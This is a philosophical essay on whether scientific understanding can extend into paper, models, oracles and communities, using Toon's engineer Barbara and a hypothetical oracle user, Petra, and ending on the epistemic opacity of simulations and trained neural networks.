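No real tool is a table of this kind. A checkerboard of 64 squares, each empty or holding an A or a B, has 3⁶⁴ possible arrangements, about 3.4 × 10³⁰. Nobody could list the outcomes for all of them, but Schelling's rule can be written in a few lines. In practice, anything that answers a wide range of new questions correctly must contain some shorter way of getting from question to answer, so it probably captures something about how the parts of the phenomenon depend on each other. Performance is therefore better evidence about real tools than the imaginary table suggests.

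But that is evidence about the tool, and Joel contributes as little with a good tide program as with the table. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski require the scientist to understand the model to some degree, but they don't say how much. Unless they set a minimum, a person who only types in questions can be part of a system that understands the tides.

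## Whether grasping can take place on paper

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski treat the model as part of understanding by denying that understanding is a mental state. Adam Toon, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, keeps the more common view that understanding is a mental state in which someone grasps how facts and principles connect. He argued in 2015 that this state is often partly outside the head. If he is right, a page of notes can be part of someone's understanding even if understanding is more than an ability to give correct answers.

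### Barbara and Dutch roll

Tom and Barbara are watching a Boeing 747 take off, and Tom asks why planes fly. He knows Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a moving fluid to its pressure. But he may never have thought of applying it to a wing, or may not know how to. Barbara, an aeronautical engineer, can work out the explanation in her head.

Tom then asks why planes experience Dutch roll, a swaying motion. Suppose a gust swings the plane's nose to port. The starboard wing gets more lift, so the plane rolls to port. The tail fin pushes the nose back, but it overshoots, and the same thing happens on the other side. Lecture notes for a graduate course at MIT take a whole page to set out the equations and four pairs of drawings to show the cycle.

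Barbara remembers the principles and the facts about the plane, but she cannot connect them in her head. She writes simplified equations, sketches a tilted plane, adds arrows to show how it will move, and sketches it again a moment later. Without paper, she might not even be able to say roughly how a change in one quantity would affect the others.

Even a very simple equation can help in this way. If Barbara ignores the roll and considers only the angle ψ by which the nose is off course, she might write

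ψ″ + cψ′ + kψ = 0

where ψ′ is how fast the angle is changing, ψ″ is how fast that rate is changing, k measures how strongly the fin pushes the nose back, and c measures how strongly the air resists the swinging. Suppose that c is 0.4 and k is 4, with time in seconds. The nose then swings to and fro about every 3.2 seconds, and the swings halve in size about every 3.5 seconds. If the air resisted twice as strongly, the swings would halve every 1.7 seconds but would still take about 3.2 seconds each. On paper, Barbara can see why. The swings shrink at a rate of c/2, which doubles, but their timing depends on k − c²/4, which only falls from 3.96 to 3.84.

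Toon thinks we would not hesitate to say that Barbara understands Dutch roll. She sees how the principles produce the motion, and some of this seeing and grasping is literal, because she does it by making marks and looking at them. Barbara is imaginary, and he accepts that only empirical work could show whether real scientists are like her. In *Epistemology as fiction*, Toon adds that she might use a plastic model plane, or just her hands, instead of making marks.

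### The argument and what it adds to Otto

The argument can be set out like this:

1. Understanding Dutch roll means knowing the relevant facts and principles and grasping how they connect.
2. Barbara understands Dutch roll.
3. She grasps the connections only by writing, drawing and looking at the results.
4. When someone thinks by working with outside materials in this way, the materials are part of the thinking.

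It follows that Barbara's understanding is partly on the paper.

Toon argues that accepting the extended mind thesis does not settle whether understanding can extend. Clark and Chalmers tried to show only that some mental states could extend beyond the body in circumstances that are easy to imagine, and their example was the beliefs of one man with an unusual notebook. This leaves open which other states can extend and how often they do, and understanding might be a harder case than belief. Toon wants to show that extended understanding is possible and also commonplace.

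Unlike Otto with his notebook, Barbara can use any sheet of paper and throw it away afterwards. Toon therefore relies on Robert Wilson and Clark's idea of a "transient extended cognitive system", a temporary combination of brain, body and outside materials that someone puts together for a task. People may put together the same kind of system many times, as when a keen crossword solver always jumbles the letters of an anagram on scrap paper.

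### Objections to Barbara's understanding

Toon argues that Barbara can understand Dutch roll even if she has to scribble to explain it. We don't say that people who need pen and paper can't do arithmetic, only that they can't do mental arithmetic. If understanding had to be unaided, scientists would understand much less of the world than we think, because their theories and data are so complicated. This is convincing about how we use the word "understand", but unaided understanding may still be worth having, since an engineer who can explain Dutch roll only with pen and paper lacks something that would be useful in a cockpit.

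Barbara can answer questions that her training didn't cover, which suggests that she isn't just following a routine, like a child who does long multiplication without knowing why it works. Toon agrees that following a routine by rote doesn't show understanding. But suppose Tom asks Barbara about a jet with swept-back wings. When the nose swings to port, the plane is still travelling in its old direction, so the air now comes from the starboard side. Because the wings are swept, the starboard wing meets this air more squarely than the port wing does, which increases the difference in lift and makes the roll stronger. Barbara can work this out by changing her sketch. People can also follow a memorised routine without paper, so using paper doesn't show that someone is working by rote.

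Barbara may instead have worked everything out in her head and be drawing only for Tom's benefit. The philosopher Paul Churchland held a general view of this kind. He thought that understanding is a pattern of activity by which a trained neural network, such as the brain, recognises something as a case of a familiar type, and that putting it into words is "an entirely secondary matter". For example, we see smoke in the kitchen and realise at once that the toast is burning. Toon replies that understanding Dutch roll is different. As in long multiplication, working on paper changes what the brain has to do as well as recording what it has done.

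The example assumes that Barbara can't manage without paper, so it can't show that real engineers draw because they need to. An experiment might show this by giving engineers a pen that leaves no visible mark. If they draw only to communicate, they should be able to work out an explanation just as well with that pen as with an ordinary one. Most people would plainly do worse at long multiplication with such a pen, but some engineers may need their sketches less than they think.

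Another suggestion is that Barbara has forgotten the explanation and is rediscovering it. The paper would then be part of her search for an explanation, not part of the understanding she gains from it. Toon answers that the same reasoning would deny understanding in ordinary cases. When Tom asks why planes fly, Barbara may have to think for a moment and picture a wing, but we don't conclude that she didn't understand flight until then. We might if she had to think hard for half an hour, but we would do so whether or not she used paper. This is a good reply, but it commits Toon to saying that Barbara understood Dutch roll before she picked up the pen.

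This commitment matters for the next objection, which is that the grasp ends up in Barbara's head and the paper was only a trigger. Suppose explicit understanding is actually seeing the connections, and implicit understanding is a disposition to see them in the right conditions. Then Barbara has implicit understanding before she writes and explicit understanding afterwards, both in her head, and paper is just one of the right conditions, like oxygen in the room. Toon replies that this ignores the evidence that inner and outer processes often work together, and asks why we should assume that the marks on the page ever get copied into the head.

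Instead of assuming an answer, we could cover the page when Barbara has finished and ask her another question. If she can answer it, the grasp is now in her head and the paper was an aid. If she needs to look at the page again, the page was more than a trigger. The comparison with oxygen is also weak. Oxygen supports everything Barbara does in the same way, whereas what is on the page depends on the problem, and a wrong sign in an equation will lead her to a wrong answer.

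However, this supports a role for the paper only while Barbara is using it. Otto's notebook contains the museum's address even when it is shut, which is why Clark and Chalmers can say that he already believes the museum is there. Barbara's paper is blank until she starts. Toon points out that she can find pen and paper almost anywhere, even at an airport, but an unused sheet in an airport shop is not part of what she understands. More plausibly, the paper is part of her grasping while she works, and at other times she has only the ability to grasp things this way again.

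Finally, understanding often comes with an "Aha!" feeling, and feelings don't occur on paper. Toon accepts that the feeling may be internal but, like Grimm, he separates it from the act of grasping, so we can't infer where grasping takes place from where the feeling occurs.

### Tom and the online course

Now suppose Tom is at his computer and has the web address of MIT's online course in aeronautics. He has access to all the information he needs, and with enough time he might work through the course and grasp why Dutch roll happens. But he clearly doesn't understand it yet. If outside materials can be part of understanding, Toon has to explain why the course materials are not part of Tom's.

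Toon can't deny that Tom understands Dutch roll by requiring all the relevant knowledge to be in the head, because he is inclined to say that Barbara might still understand it if she needed a prompt card to recall the equations. Instead he turns to the conditions of trust and availability that Otto's notebook meets. If understanding requires believing the relevant facts, the conditions for extended understanding must be at least as strict as those for extended belief. Even if Tom always has his computer with him, he can't easily get at the information about Dutch roll, and he probably won't accept it automatically if he has to piece it together from several sources. Toon adds that we are reluctant to say that people understand something if they explain it very slowly or hesitantly, as Tom would. He offers these only as rough considerations.

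The standards of easy access, automatic trust and speed do exclude Tom, but not for the right reason. If the course had a good search function and Tom trusted MIT completely, he could find the page on Dutch roll in seconds and read it out confidently. He would then meet all three standards, but he would understand Dutch roll no better than Joel understands the tides when he recites NASA's explanation. Barbara does rather badly by the same standards. She doesn't always have paper with her, she may need several minutes, and she will check her algebra before accepting a result that looks odd. Toon himself later says that grasping something complex can take prolonged and highly skilled work with outside materials.

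Skill seems a better way to distinguish Barbara from Tom. Tom could learn to explain Dutch roll, but Barbara has already learned. Most adults could learn Portuguese with a course and a couple of years, but we don't say they speak it. *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) describes a kind of understanding that consists in having skills, which differ from other abilities in being learnable, specific to a task and partly under our control. Barbara's way of working with equations and sketches is a skill of this sort. Tom is skilled at finding web pages, but that is a different task.

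Toon comes close to this answer elsewhere in his paper. Philosophers often say that scientists come to understand an explanation by "internalising" it. He thinks that they learn to interact in the right way with the equations, graphs and diagrams that express it. Tom has the diagrams on his screen but hasn't learned to do this.

We can find out who has the skill by asking new questions. When someone asks about swept wings, Barbara changes her sketch, while Tom looks for a page about them and is stuck if there isn't one. Understanding comes in degrees, so we should expect cases in between rather than a sharp boundary. After six weeks of the course, Tom might handle the equation for ψ but not the roll. After twenty years in management, Barbara might need a textbook open in front of her as well as the prompt card.

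Toon can use skill to distinguish Barbara from Tom, but this shows only what Barbara has to contribute and leaves open whether the paper is also part of her understanding. A critic could argue that her understanding must be in her brain and body, because she and Tom could have the same pen and paper and the whole difference between them would be there. But a shared part can still contribute to what only one of them can do. If two cars have identical wheels but only one has an engine, the engine explains why only that car can move, but the wheels are still part of what makes it move.

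### Whether understanding is a better case than belief

Toon thinks defenders of extended cognition should talk less about belief and more about understanding. People disagree about whether Otto believes what is in his notebook, and embedded cognition is attractive partly because it doesn't require us to say that he does. But Toon thinks everyone would say that Barbara understands Dutch roll, so common sense seems to favour the extended view here.

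Saying that Barbara understands Dutch roll, however, commits us to much less than saying that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street before he looks it up. If Otto has that belief, it must be partly in the notebook, because the address isn't in his head. But we can say that Barbara understands Dutch roll without deciding whether the paper is part of her understanding. This may be why her case is less controversial.

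On Toon's account, an embedded theorist would have to call Barbara's understanding a hybrid of cognitive processes in her head and non-cognitive ones on paper, and so not strictly a cognitive state. That would be an odd description of a good example of scientific thinking. But the embedded theorist could instead say that Barbara's understanding is entirely in her and consists of her knowledge and her skill in using paper, just as a carpenter's skill is in the carpenter even though it is no use without a saw.

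Toon doesn't claim to settle this dispute. He argues that on either view, anyone investigating scientific understanding should study scientists working with their usual tools and not in artificial experiments. This is sensible advice, and an embedded theorist can follow it without accepting that the paper is part of anyone's thinking.

### Grasping and ability

The embedded theorist's reply treats Barbara's understanding as an ability, and Toon considers two versions of this view. On the behavioural version, understanding Dutch roll is just doing certain things successfully, such as applying the right formulas, and not a state or process that explains how Barbara does them. Asking whether her understanding is inside or outside her head then makes no sense, at least in the sense that divides extended from embedded cognition. On the other version, understanding is the state or process that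 underlies the ability. Someone who thinks this state is internal can say that paper is only part of the context in which Barbara uses her ability.

Toon objects that the internal version would make understanding a different thing in different cases. If Barbara used diagrams, her understanding would be a sort of visual reasoning, and if she used formulas, something else. But his own view has the same problem. He says that understanding probably involves an assortment of acts, such as moving a pen and recognising patterns, and he later allows that graphs, plastic models and gestures may each need a different account. If these are all cases of understanding because they are all ways of grasping, an internalist can likewise say that diagrams and formulas both provide understanding because both enable Barbara to answer what-if questions.

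The two approaches are closer than they first appear, because the marks of grasping that Toon takes from Grimm are themselves abilities. *Explicating objectual understanding*, which argues that understanding comes in degrees, equates grasping a theory with being able to use it. The remaining dispute is whether there is a further state behind the ability, with parts that we can locate.

Toon (2020), in *Minds, materials and metaphors*, proposes a view of the mind that makes such locations doubtful. He compares talk about beliefs to calling Italy a boot. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the boot tells us something true about the coast, although there is no boot. Similarly, when we say that Inga believes the museum is on 53rd Street, we mean that she behaves as if she had the address in an inner notebook, although there is no such notebook. Clark and Chalmers start with inner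 records and argue that some extend into notebooks, whereas Toon thinks the idea of inner records is itself a metaphor taken from real notebooks.

In *Inner World as a Useful Fiction*, an interview with Mölder (2023), Toon says that asking where beliefs are seems silly, like asking which shoulder someone has a chip on. It is hard to see why "Where is the understanding?", the title of his 2015 paper, would be a better question. But his description of Barbara doesn't depend on the title. We can still ask what her hands, her eyes and the paper each do when she connects the principles to the plane.

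This is compatible with Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's claim that a scientist and a model understand as a pair, even though they call their own notion of understanding behavioural. Their claim is about who understands, and we can ask that without asking where the understanding is, just as we can ask whether one person or two wrote a novel without asking where the writing was located.

However, if understanding is only a matter of giving correct answers, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski lose an argument for their claim. They rest that claim on extended cognition, and the case for extended cognition concerns which physical things carry out a process of thought. On that definition, understanding isn't a process that a model could be part of. We can't determine from the answers alone whether a sociologist and Schelling's checkerboard understand segregation together or the sociologist understands it by using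 the checkerboard. To decide, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would have to look at how the pair produces its answers, or find some other reason to count a person and a model as one subject. Toon doesn't need such a reason, because on his view Barbara is still the one who understands, even when part of her grasp is on the page.

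## Whose understanding it is: the scientist, the scientist with the tool, or the community

Philosophers who study understanding usually ask what is understood, what state of mind understanding involves and what standards it has to meet. Toon also asks who or what does the understanding, and points out that most writers assume it is an individual scientist. He agrees in the case of Barbara, the engineer who needs pen and paper to explain Dutch roll. The paper is part of the physical basis of her understanding, but she is the one who understands. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would say that Barbara and her model of the plane understand it together. The choice seems to matter little in Barbara's case, but it matters more when the person contributes almost nothing.

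### A researcher and an oracle

Suppose Petra works in an aeronautics department that owns an oracle, a machine that answers every what-if question correctly. She knows no aerodynamics. When someone asks her what would happen to a plane with swept-back wings, she types in the question word for word and reads out the answer. Given 100 questions about Dutch roll, Petra and the oracle together would answer all of them, and Petra alone would answer none. Barbara might answer 80 with paper and 10 without it.

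Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's with-and-without comparison implies that Petra and the oracle together understand Dutch roll better than Barbara and her paper do, because the oracle adds 100 correct answers and the paper adds 70. The oracle may work out each reply from the laws of motion, so one can't object, as one might with a table of answers, that looking something up is not inferring. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also require users to understand their models to some degree, and Petra doesn't understand the oracle at all. But the main reason for that requirement was that users have to judge where a model stops applying, which Petra never has to do with an infallible oracle.

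They might accept the result. They hold that what goes on in individual minds bears on scientific understanding only indirectly, through the inferences people make in public, and Petra's public performance is flawless. This is consistent, but it gives Petra much the same role that a loudspeaker would have in the subject that does the understanding.

Toon would surely want to deny that Petra understands Dutch roll, but the standards of access, trust and speed by which he excludes Tom and his online course do not exclude her. She has the oracle beside her, trusts it completely and answers at once. Toon also says that people who follow a procedure by rote are unlikely to cope with changes or to anticipate what would happen in other circumstances. But Petra copes with every change by typing it into the oracle, so even new questions, which are a good way to tell Barbara from Tom, will not reveal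 that she lacks understanding.

Now suppose that a surgeon puts the oracle inside Petra's skull, so that the replies simply occur to her. She would say that swept wings make the roll stronger, but she wouldn't see why. If she wondered why, another sentence would occur to her, and she would accept it in the same way. Most people would say that Petra had an uncanny gift, not that she understood planes. By the parity principle, the oracle should have the same status inside her head as outside it, and it doesn't give her understanding in either place. So she doesn't lack understanding because the oracle is outside her head.

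### Systems that compute and people who know

Hutchins argued that a ship's navigation team and its instruments together have cognitive properties that no single sailor has. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who spent years observing large physics experiments at CERN, went further in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), arguing that the experiment itself replaces the individual physicist as the knower. Hundreds of people build and run such an experiment, and its papers list them all as authors, usually in alphabetical order.

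Giere, in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, accepts much of this picture. In the mid-1980s he spent a lot of time at Indiana University's cyclotron, which fires light nuclei at heavy ones. He photographed the instruments, sometimes taking great pains to show one on its own, and later decided that this approach was a complete mistake. He thinks "Who is gathering the data?" is a poor question to ask about the cyclotron, because the accelerator, detectors, computers and everyone working on the experiment gather the data together. Understanding how they do so also requires knowing how the people are organised. For example, the physicists who watch the data come in have usually helped to design the experiment, while technicians keep the accelerator in tune.

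If a cognitive system includes machines, its boundary is not obvious. The cyclotron in Indiana runs on electricity from a power station that burns coal from the western United States, and Giere does not want the system to extend all the way to Montana. He suggests asking which features affect the output in scientifically relevant ways. Replacing a detector could change an experiment's result, but buying the same kind of coal from another mine could not. This test places both Barbara's paper and Petra's oracle inside the system.

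But Giere denies that a system that does cognitive work must also know things, let alone have a mind. He attributes knowledge and responsibility only to people. If a published measurement turns out to be wrong, we expect a person, not the detector, to account for the mistake. Vaesen, in *Giere’s (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, objects that this is not really distributed cognition, because it still has all the marks of the individual cognition it was supposed to replace. Giere's reply, *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, rejects the parity principle and argues that distributed cognition is centered on humans but not confined to them.

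This is a sensible way to talk about laboratories, and it suggests a plausible verdict on Petra. She and the oracle form a system that produces answers, and she knows the answers because she has an excellent source. If understanding also belongs only to people, then no one in the room understands Dutch roll. But Giere's restriction only determines who is eligible to understand. Petra and Barbara are both human, so the restriction can't explain the difference between them. It would also rule out machine understanding in advance, which needs a separate argument.

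### What a community can understand

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski call scientific understanding "essentially collective", and Rice (2022), in *Scientific Representation and Understanding*, develops a similar idea in more detail. For Rice, a community understands a phenomenon by having information about how the phenomenon would or would not change in various circumstances. Different groups use different models, which often conflict. One group may study the effects of varying genes and ignore the environment, while another varies the environment and holds genes fixed. Some of the information comes from models that scientists have since abandoned, such as Bohr's model of the atom. The combined information almost always goes beyond what any individual scientist grasps or could grasp.

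*Friends with benefits! Distributed cognition* describes two ways of thinking about such a community. We can start with individual inquirers and treat the community as a collection of them, or start with the community and define a scientist as a member of it. Rice's approach is closer to the second. On this view, even what a model represents depends mainly on how the community has used and interpreted it, not on what its builder intended.

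However, someone still has to work out how the collected information fits together. Suppose one group finds that a gene makes a plant 10 centimetres taller in ordinary soil, and another finds that fertiliser makes plants without the gene 15 centimetres taller. A plant with both might be 25 centimetres taller, or it might gain much less if the gene works by helping the roots to find nutrients that the fertiliser supplies anyway. The two groups' results, even taken together, do not show which would happen.

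Rice says that interactions between scientists integrate the different pieces. This seems right, and it suggests when we should credit a community with understanding. Nobody has to see the whole, but wherever one result depends on another, somebody has to see how. When people say that scientists at CERN understand why particles have mass, they probably mean something like this.

Now suppose that every aeronautics department replaces its engineers with people like Petra. The departments' collective ability to make correct what-if inferences would improve, so by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard science would understand flight better than ever. Rice can resist this conclusion by holding that a model produces understanding only when scientists bring their own experience, background assumptions and goals to interpreting and using it. People who only pass on replies bring none of these. If Petra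 instead worked among many engineers, they could use her answers as they use tables of measurements, and the community might come to understand more even if she did not.

### Success that belongs to someone else

Another diagnosis is that Petra's success isn't really hers. John Greco, Wayne Riggs and Ernest Sosa have defended the credit theory of knowledge, which holds that people know something only if they deserve credit for getting it right. If the wind blows a bad archer's arrow into a boar, the hit isn't due to the archer's skill, and a lucky true belief fails to be knowledge for the same reason. On the strongest reading of Greco's version, the person's reliable faculties must be the most salient part of what explains the true belief.

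Vaesen (2010), in *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4*, argues that ordinary tools refute this theory. He imagines the archer's bow mounted on a tripod, perfectly aimed, with a "shoot" button. The archer now hits the target reliably, but mostly because of the equipment. Similarly, someone who looks at a good thermometer knows the temperature of the room, but the thermometer's maker seems to explain this success at least as well as the person reading it. We would blame the maker for a wrong reading, so it would be unfair to give the maker no credit for a right one. If the person reading the thermometer still knows the temperature, knowledge does not require this kind of credit. Kelp (2011) replies that such cases raise no new problem, and that several existing theories can deal with them in familiar ways.

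Duncan Pritchard, whose 2010 paper Kelp also criticises, holds that knowledge always involves cognitive ability but that abilities can extend into devices. The success need only be creditable to the person's abilities to a significant degree, but the device must be properly integrated with the rest of the person's thinking. Roughly, a reliable gadget that someone secretly attached to Petra's head would not qualify, but it could if she found out what it was, learned that it was reliable and began checking it and her other sources against each other.

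Petra can do all this with the oracle. She knows what it is and has seen its record, and she would stop using it if it told her that planes have no wings. So she may well know that swept wings make Dutch roll stronger, just as Maya knows that the moon causes the tides. But she can know this without understanding it. Elsewhere Pritchard argues that we can sometimes get knowledge with little effort, whereas understanding is always an achievement. If he is right, Vaesen's cases may show that people can know something without deserving credit for it, but not that they can understand it without deserving credit.

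Seneca describes a rich Roman, Calvisius Sabinus, who had a terrible memory. He bought a slave who knew Homer by heart, another who knew Hesiod, and others for the lyric poets, and had them prompt him with verses at dinner. He believed that he knew whatever anyone in his household knew. Wheeler, in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, observes that credit theorists typically assume the relevant abilities are inside the knower's head. That assumption would rule out Sabinus's claim, but anyone who accepts extended cognition needs a better reason to reject it. One could perhaps argue that he knew the lines, but it would be much harder to argue that he understood the poems.

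*What "extended me" knows* (2015) considers the possibility of "extended knowers", whose intellectual virtues depend partly on systems outside the body. But credit theories are hard to combine with the extended mind. Clark accepts that Otto's notebook would stop being part of his mind if he began to double-check it, whereas Pritchard wants users to be alert to a device's failings. These views are compatible only if a user who is ready to check the device, but rarely does, is alert enough. *Evaluating distributed cognition* (2014) instead adapts the credit theory to collaborative science.

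The credit condition also seems to separate Petra from Barbara, since the oracle mostly explains Petra's correct answers and skill mostly explains Barbara's. But which explanation is most salient depends on what we are comparing. If we ask why Barbara could explain Dutch roll on Tuesday but not on Monday, the most salient explanation is that she had paper to write on only on Tuesday. The credit condition therefore doesn't give a stable result until we decide which comparison to make.

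### Skills and responsibility

Stuart makes credit part of the definition of practical understanding. Someone practically understands a system if they have the skills to manipulate it successfully and robustly to achieve their goals, and deserve praise for having gained those skills. A person with 20/20 vision doesn't understand more than a person with slightly worse sight, because good eyesight is an ability but not an achievement, whereas a radiologist who has learned to see tumours in X-rays does understand more. Stuart also argues that understanding an explanation often requires practical understanding, because people have to learn to grasp explanations.

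Barbara clearly meets this definition. Petra has no skill worth mentioning if she only copies out other people's questions. But if she learned to ask better questions than her visitors do, Stuart would say that she has some understanding of what she can do with the oracle. He also allows that skill with a tool can indirectly bring understanding of whatever the tool is for. It isn't clear how much of that understanding Petra would gain, since a journalist can be very good at interviewing physicists and still understand little physics.

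The same difficulty arises for groups. Stuart holds that a laboratory has practical understanding of a system if at least some of its members have the right skills and at least some are responsible for having them. The members can combine their skills with the abilities of their machines, even if the machines deserve no credit. He concludes that any laboratory that uses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has some understanding of protein folding. That is too generous, because a laboratory could use AlphaFold exactly as Petra uses the oracle, by sending in sequences and filing the predicted shapes.

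Most laboratories do more than this. In *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) examine how researchers use trained models in language processing and neuroscience. They argue that displacement comes in degrees, depending on which tasks people hand over, and that scientists still have to create the models, test them and interpret their outputs. This is a good reason to look at a whole research practice and not just at a program's outputs. But the tasks people keep can change, and a researcher who handed over all three would be in Petra's position.

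The requirement of responsibility is also doubtful. Suppose Barbara owed her skill to an operation last night instead of to years of study. She would deserve no praise for it, but if we watched her change her sketch to deal with swept wings, we would surely say she understood what she was doing. Stuart could reply that science is mainly interested in the praiseworthy kind of understanding, and he does allow for another kind when a task is very easy. But explaining Dutch roll is not easy, so by his definition this Barbara would not understand it. It seems better to say that she understands because she has the skill, and that working for it would have made her admirable as well.

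### What Barbara does that Petra does not

A satisfactory condition should exclude Petra with the oracle and include Barbara with her paper. Most of the obvious candidates fail:

| Condition | Petra with the oracle | Barbara with paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gives correct answers to what-if questions | Yes | Mostly |
| Gives them without outside help | No | Rarely |
| Has the tool always at hand and trusts it automatically | Yes | No |
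| Knows that the tool is reliable and would notice gross faults | Yes | Yes |
| Deserves praise for her skills | No, unless asking counts | Yes, unless she got them overnight |
| Does some of the work of connecting the principles to the plane | No | Yes |

Only the last condition gives the right verdict on both of them, however the details of the cases vary. It requires Barbara to choose the equations, see which terms matter and read the next step off the sketch, but she doesn't have to do all the connecting, or do any of it in her head.

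We can test for this by keeping the tool the same and changing the person. Anyone else who can read and type would still score 100 at Petra's keyboard, but if Petra takes over Barbara's pen and paper, the score falls from 80 to 0. This test also specifies the comparison that the credit theory left open. Barbara's paper explains why she does better on Tuesday than on Monday, but not why she does better than Petra with the same paper.

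Mistakes provide a second test. Barbara's equation for the angle of the nose includes a term for air resistance. If she accidentally puts a minus sign in front of that term, the swings will grow instead of dying away. She will probably notice, because she knows what resistance should do, and will look for the error. If a faulty oracle told Petra that the swings would grow, she would read it out.

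Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could adopt the last condition, but they would have to give up the idea that it makes little difference who or what does the inferring. Toon could adopt it easily, since connecting principles to a case is what he means by grasping. The condition leaves open whether Barbara understands or Barbara and the paper do, but there is some reason to prefer Toon's answer. Barbara can throw the page away, explain Dutch roll again tomorrow on another one, and correct today's mistake. It is more natural to say that one person understood it on both days than that two different pairs did. This reason does not count against communities, since they can also last and correct themselves in this way.

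Many scientists are somewhere between Petra and Barbara. An engineer might write down the equations for a new plane and leave a computer to solve them. She does some of the connecting herself, because she knows which equations to write and Petra wouldn't. But if the computer takes ten million steps to get from the equations to the plane's motion, and the engineer can't follow them, she may be unable to say why this plane sways more than the last one.

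## Simulations and trained networks whose workings cannot be followed

An engineer who uses a computer to solve her equations knows what it is calculating but can't follow the calculation. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning roughly the steps that matter to whether its result is right. The same simulation can therefore be opaque to its user and much less so to its programmer. Opacity is also very common under this definition, since not knowing one relevant step is enough to make even a pocket calculator opaque to nearly everyone who owns one.

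The brain is opaque too. The engineer can't list the neural steps by which she recognizes that a minus sign is wrong, yet everyone agrees that neurons are vehicles of understanding. If opacity alone ruled out a device, it would rule out neurons as well.

One could answer that the engineer doesn't need to know about her neurons, because she can explain the mistake by describing what air resistance does to a plane. This is a good answer, but it changes the requirement. She now has to say how the result depends on the plane, and she may be able to do that for a computer's result too, without following the computer's steps.

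### Not knowing the steps and not knowing the rule

Suppose the simulation shows the new plane swaying more than the old one, and the two planes differ only in their wings and tail fins. The engineer can run the simulation again with the new wings and the old fin. If the extra sway disappears, she knows the new fin makes the difference. She still hasn't followed the ten million steps, but she wrote the equations they solve, and she can change one thing at a time.

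A trained network is almost the reverse. Each step is simple. The program multiplies numbers, adds them up and, in the most common design, replaces any negative total with zero. But nobody wrote the rule that these steps carry out together. Buijsman and Durán point out that, at least outside neuroscience, nothing in such a network explicitly represents a physical quantity.

For example, a tiny network might learn how strong gravity is at distances between 1 and 3 units from a star, where the strength at 1 unit is 1. After training, it might compute

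f(r) = 1 − 0.75(r − 1) + 0.611 × max(0, r − 2)

where r is the distance and "max" means the larger of the two numbers. This gives 1 at a distance of 1, 0.25 at 2 and 0.11 at 3, as the inverse-square law does. At 2.5 it gives 0.18, which is close to the correct 0.16. But at 4 it gives −0.03 instead of 0.06, so the star would push things away. Nobody could tell from the numbers 0.75 and 0.611 that the network was imitating an inverse-square law, and real networks have millions of such numbers.

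Páez explains why a list of all these numbers, or weights, would not help. In a linear system, we can work out each input's contribution separately, but in a network the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. He adds that a network can predict about equally well with many different settings of its weights. This suggests that we can learn little about the world from the particular weights, even when a network's files are public and we can look them up.

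Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, distinguishes knowing how a network turns inputs into outputs from knowing how its outputs bear on the phenomenon being studied. Computer scientists usually want the first kind of knowledge, while biologists or physicists usually want the second.

### Whether opacity prevents understanding

Some philosophers think that opaque networks can predict but cannot provide understanding. Buijsman and Durán describe a 2022 argument for this view by Srećković and colleagues. A network searches for correlations without a theory that would show which of them are causal. Because the network is opaque, scientists can't tell which correlations it has found, so they can't design experiments to look for the causes.

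In climate research, for example, scientists trained a network to replace a slow part of a climate model. It was very accurate in tests, but it failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 °C, which took temperatures above those in its training data. This is a serious limitation, because people build climate models largely to find out what would happen in a warmer world. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh attributes the failure to the network not representing the physical processes involved.

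Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that opacity matters much less than this. In her view, the limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Oh illustrates her view with Schelling's checkerboard, which explains segregation in a real city only if there is evidence that people there behave like the agents. Following every move on the board does not provide that evidence. On this view, a network that nobody can follow may still provide understanding if enough evidence links it to the phenomenon.

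Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, who regards simulations as arguments, replied to Sullivan. They accept her claim for a weak kind of understanding, but argue that people who don't understand a network cannot use it to explain why something happens.

One of Sullivan's own examples seems to support them. Networks can classify photographs of skin lesions as cancerous or harmless, and doctors have plenty of evidence that a lesion's appearance is linked to cancer. A doctor could smooth the edge of a lesion in a photograph and see whether the network's classification changes. This would show what the network responds to, but not what would help the patient, since smoothing the edge of a real lesion would not cure the cancer. If the doctor knows from other research why cancers have ragged edges, the explanation comes from that research, and the network adds only a diagnosis.

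Oh sides with Sullivan and argues that scientists can understand phenomena through networks if they interpret the networks after training. Scientists draw a hypothesis about the world from an interpretation, test it, and use the result to interpret the network better. Critics object that such interpretations are never fully accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out that if a simpler model matched the network perfectly, nobody would need the network. Oh answers that an interpretation can be good enough within stated limits, and that we already trust human experts whose accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable. In studies by Merim Bilalić and colleagues, experts' attention often did not match their accounts of what they were doing.

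This is a reasonable defence of using interpretations to find hypotheses. But Oh admits that many popular methods have done no better than chance at identifying what a network's output depends on. Once scientists have tested a hypothesis, they can understand the phenomenon through it, with or without the network.

### Measuring instruments that learn

Perhaps we should compare trained networks with measuring instruments, such as thermometers, instead of theories. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes them as measuring instruments that learn. The makers of an ordinary instrument decide in advance how its readings will depend on what it measures, justify this by physics and check it by calibration. A network learns this relation from training data, so two networks trained on different data may measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. Users often can't see the data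 and don't know under what conditions the network will fail. Knowing why it gave a certain reading may not be enough for them to judge whether the reading is valid.

An opaque instrument can still be a good source of knowledge. Durán and Nico Formanek hold that people are justified in believing a program's results if the program is reliable, which they can judge from tests, its past record and expert opinion. But a reliable source of knowledge isn't necessarily part of a person's understanding. Few people would say that a thermometer is part of anyone's understanding of heat, for example.

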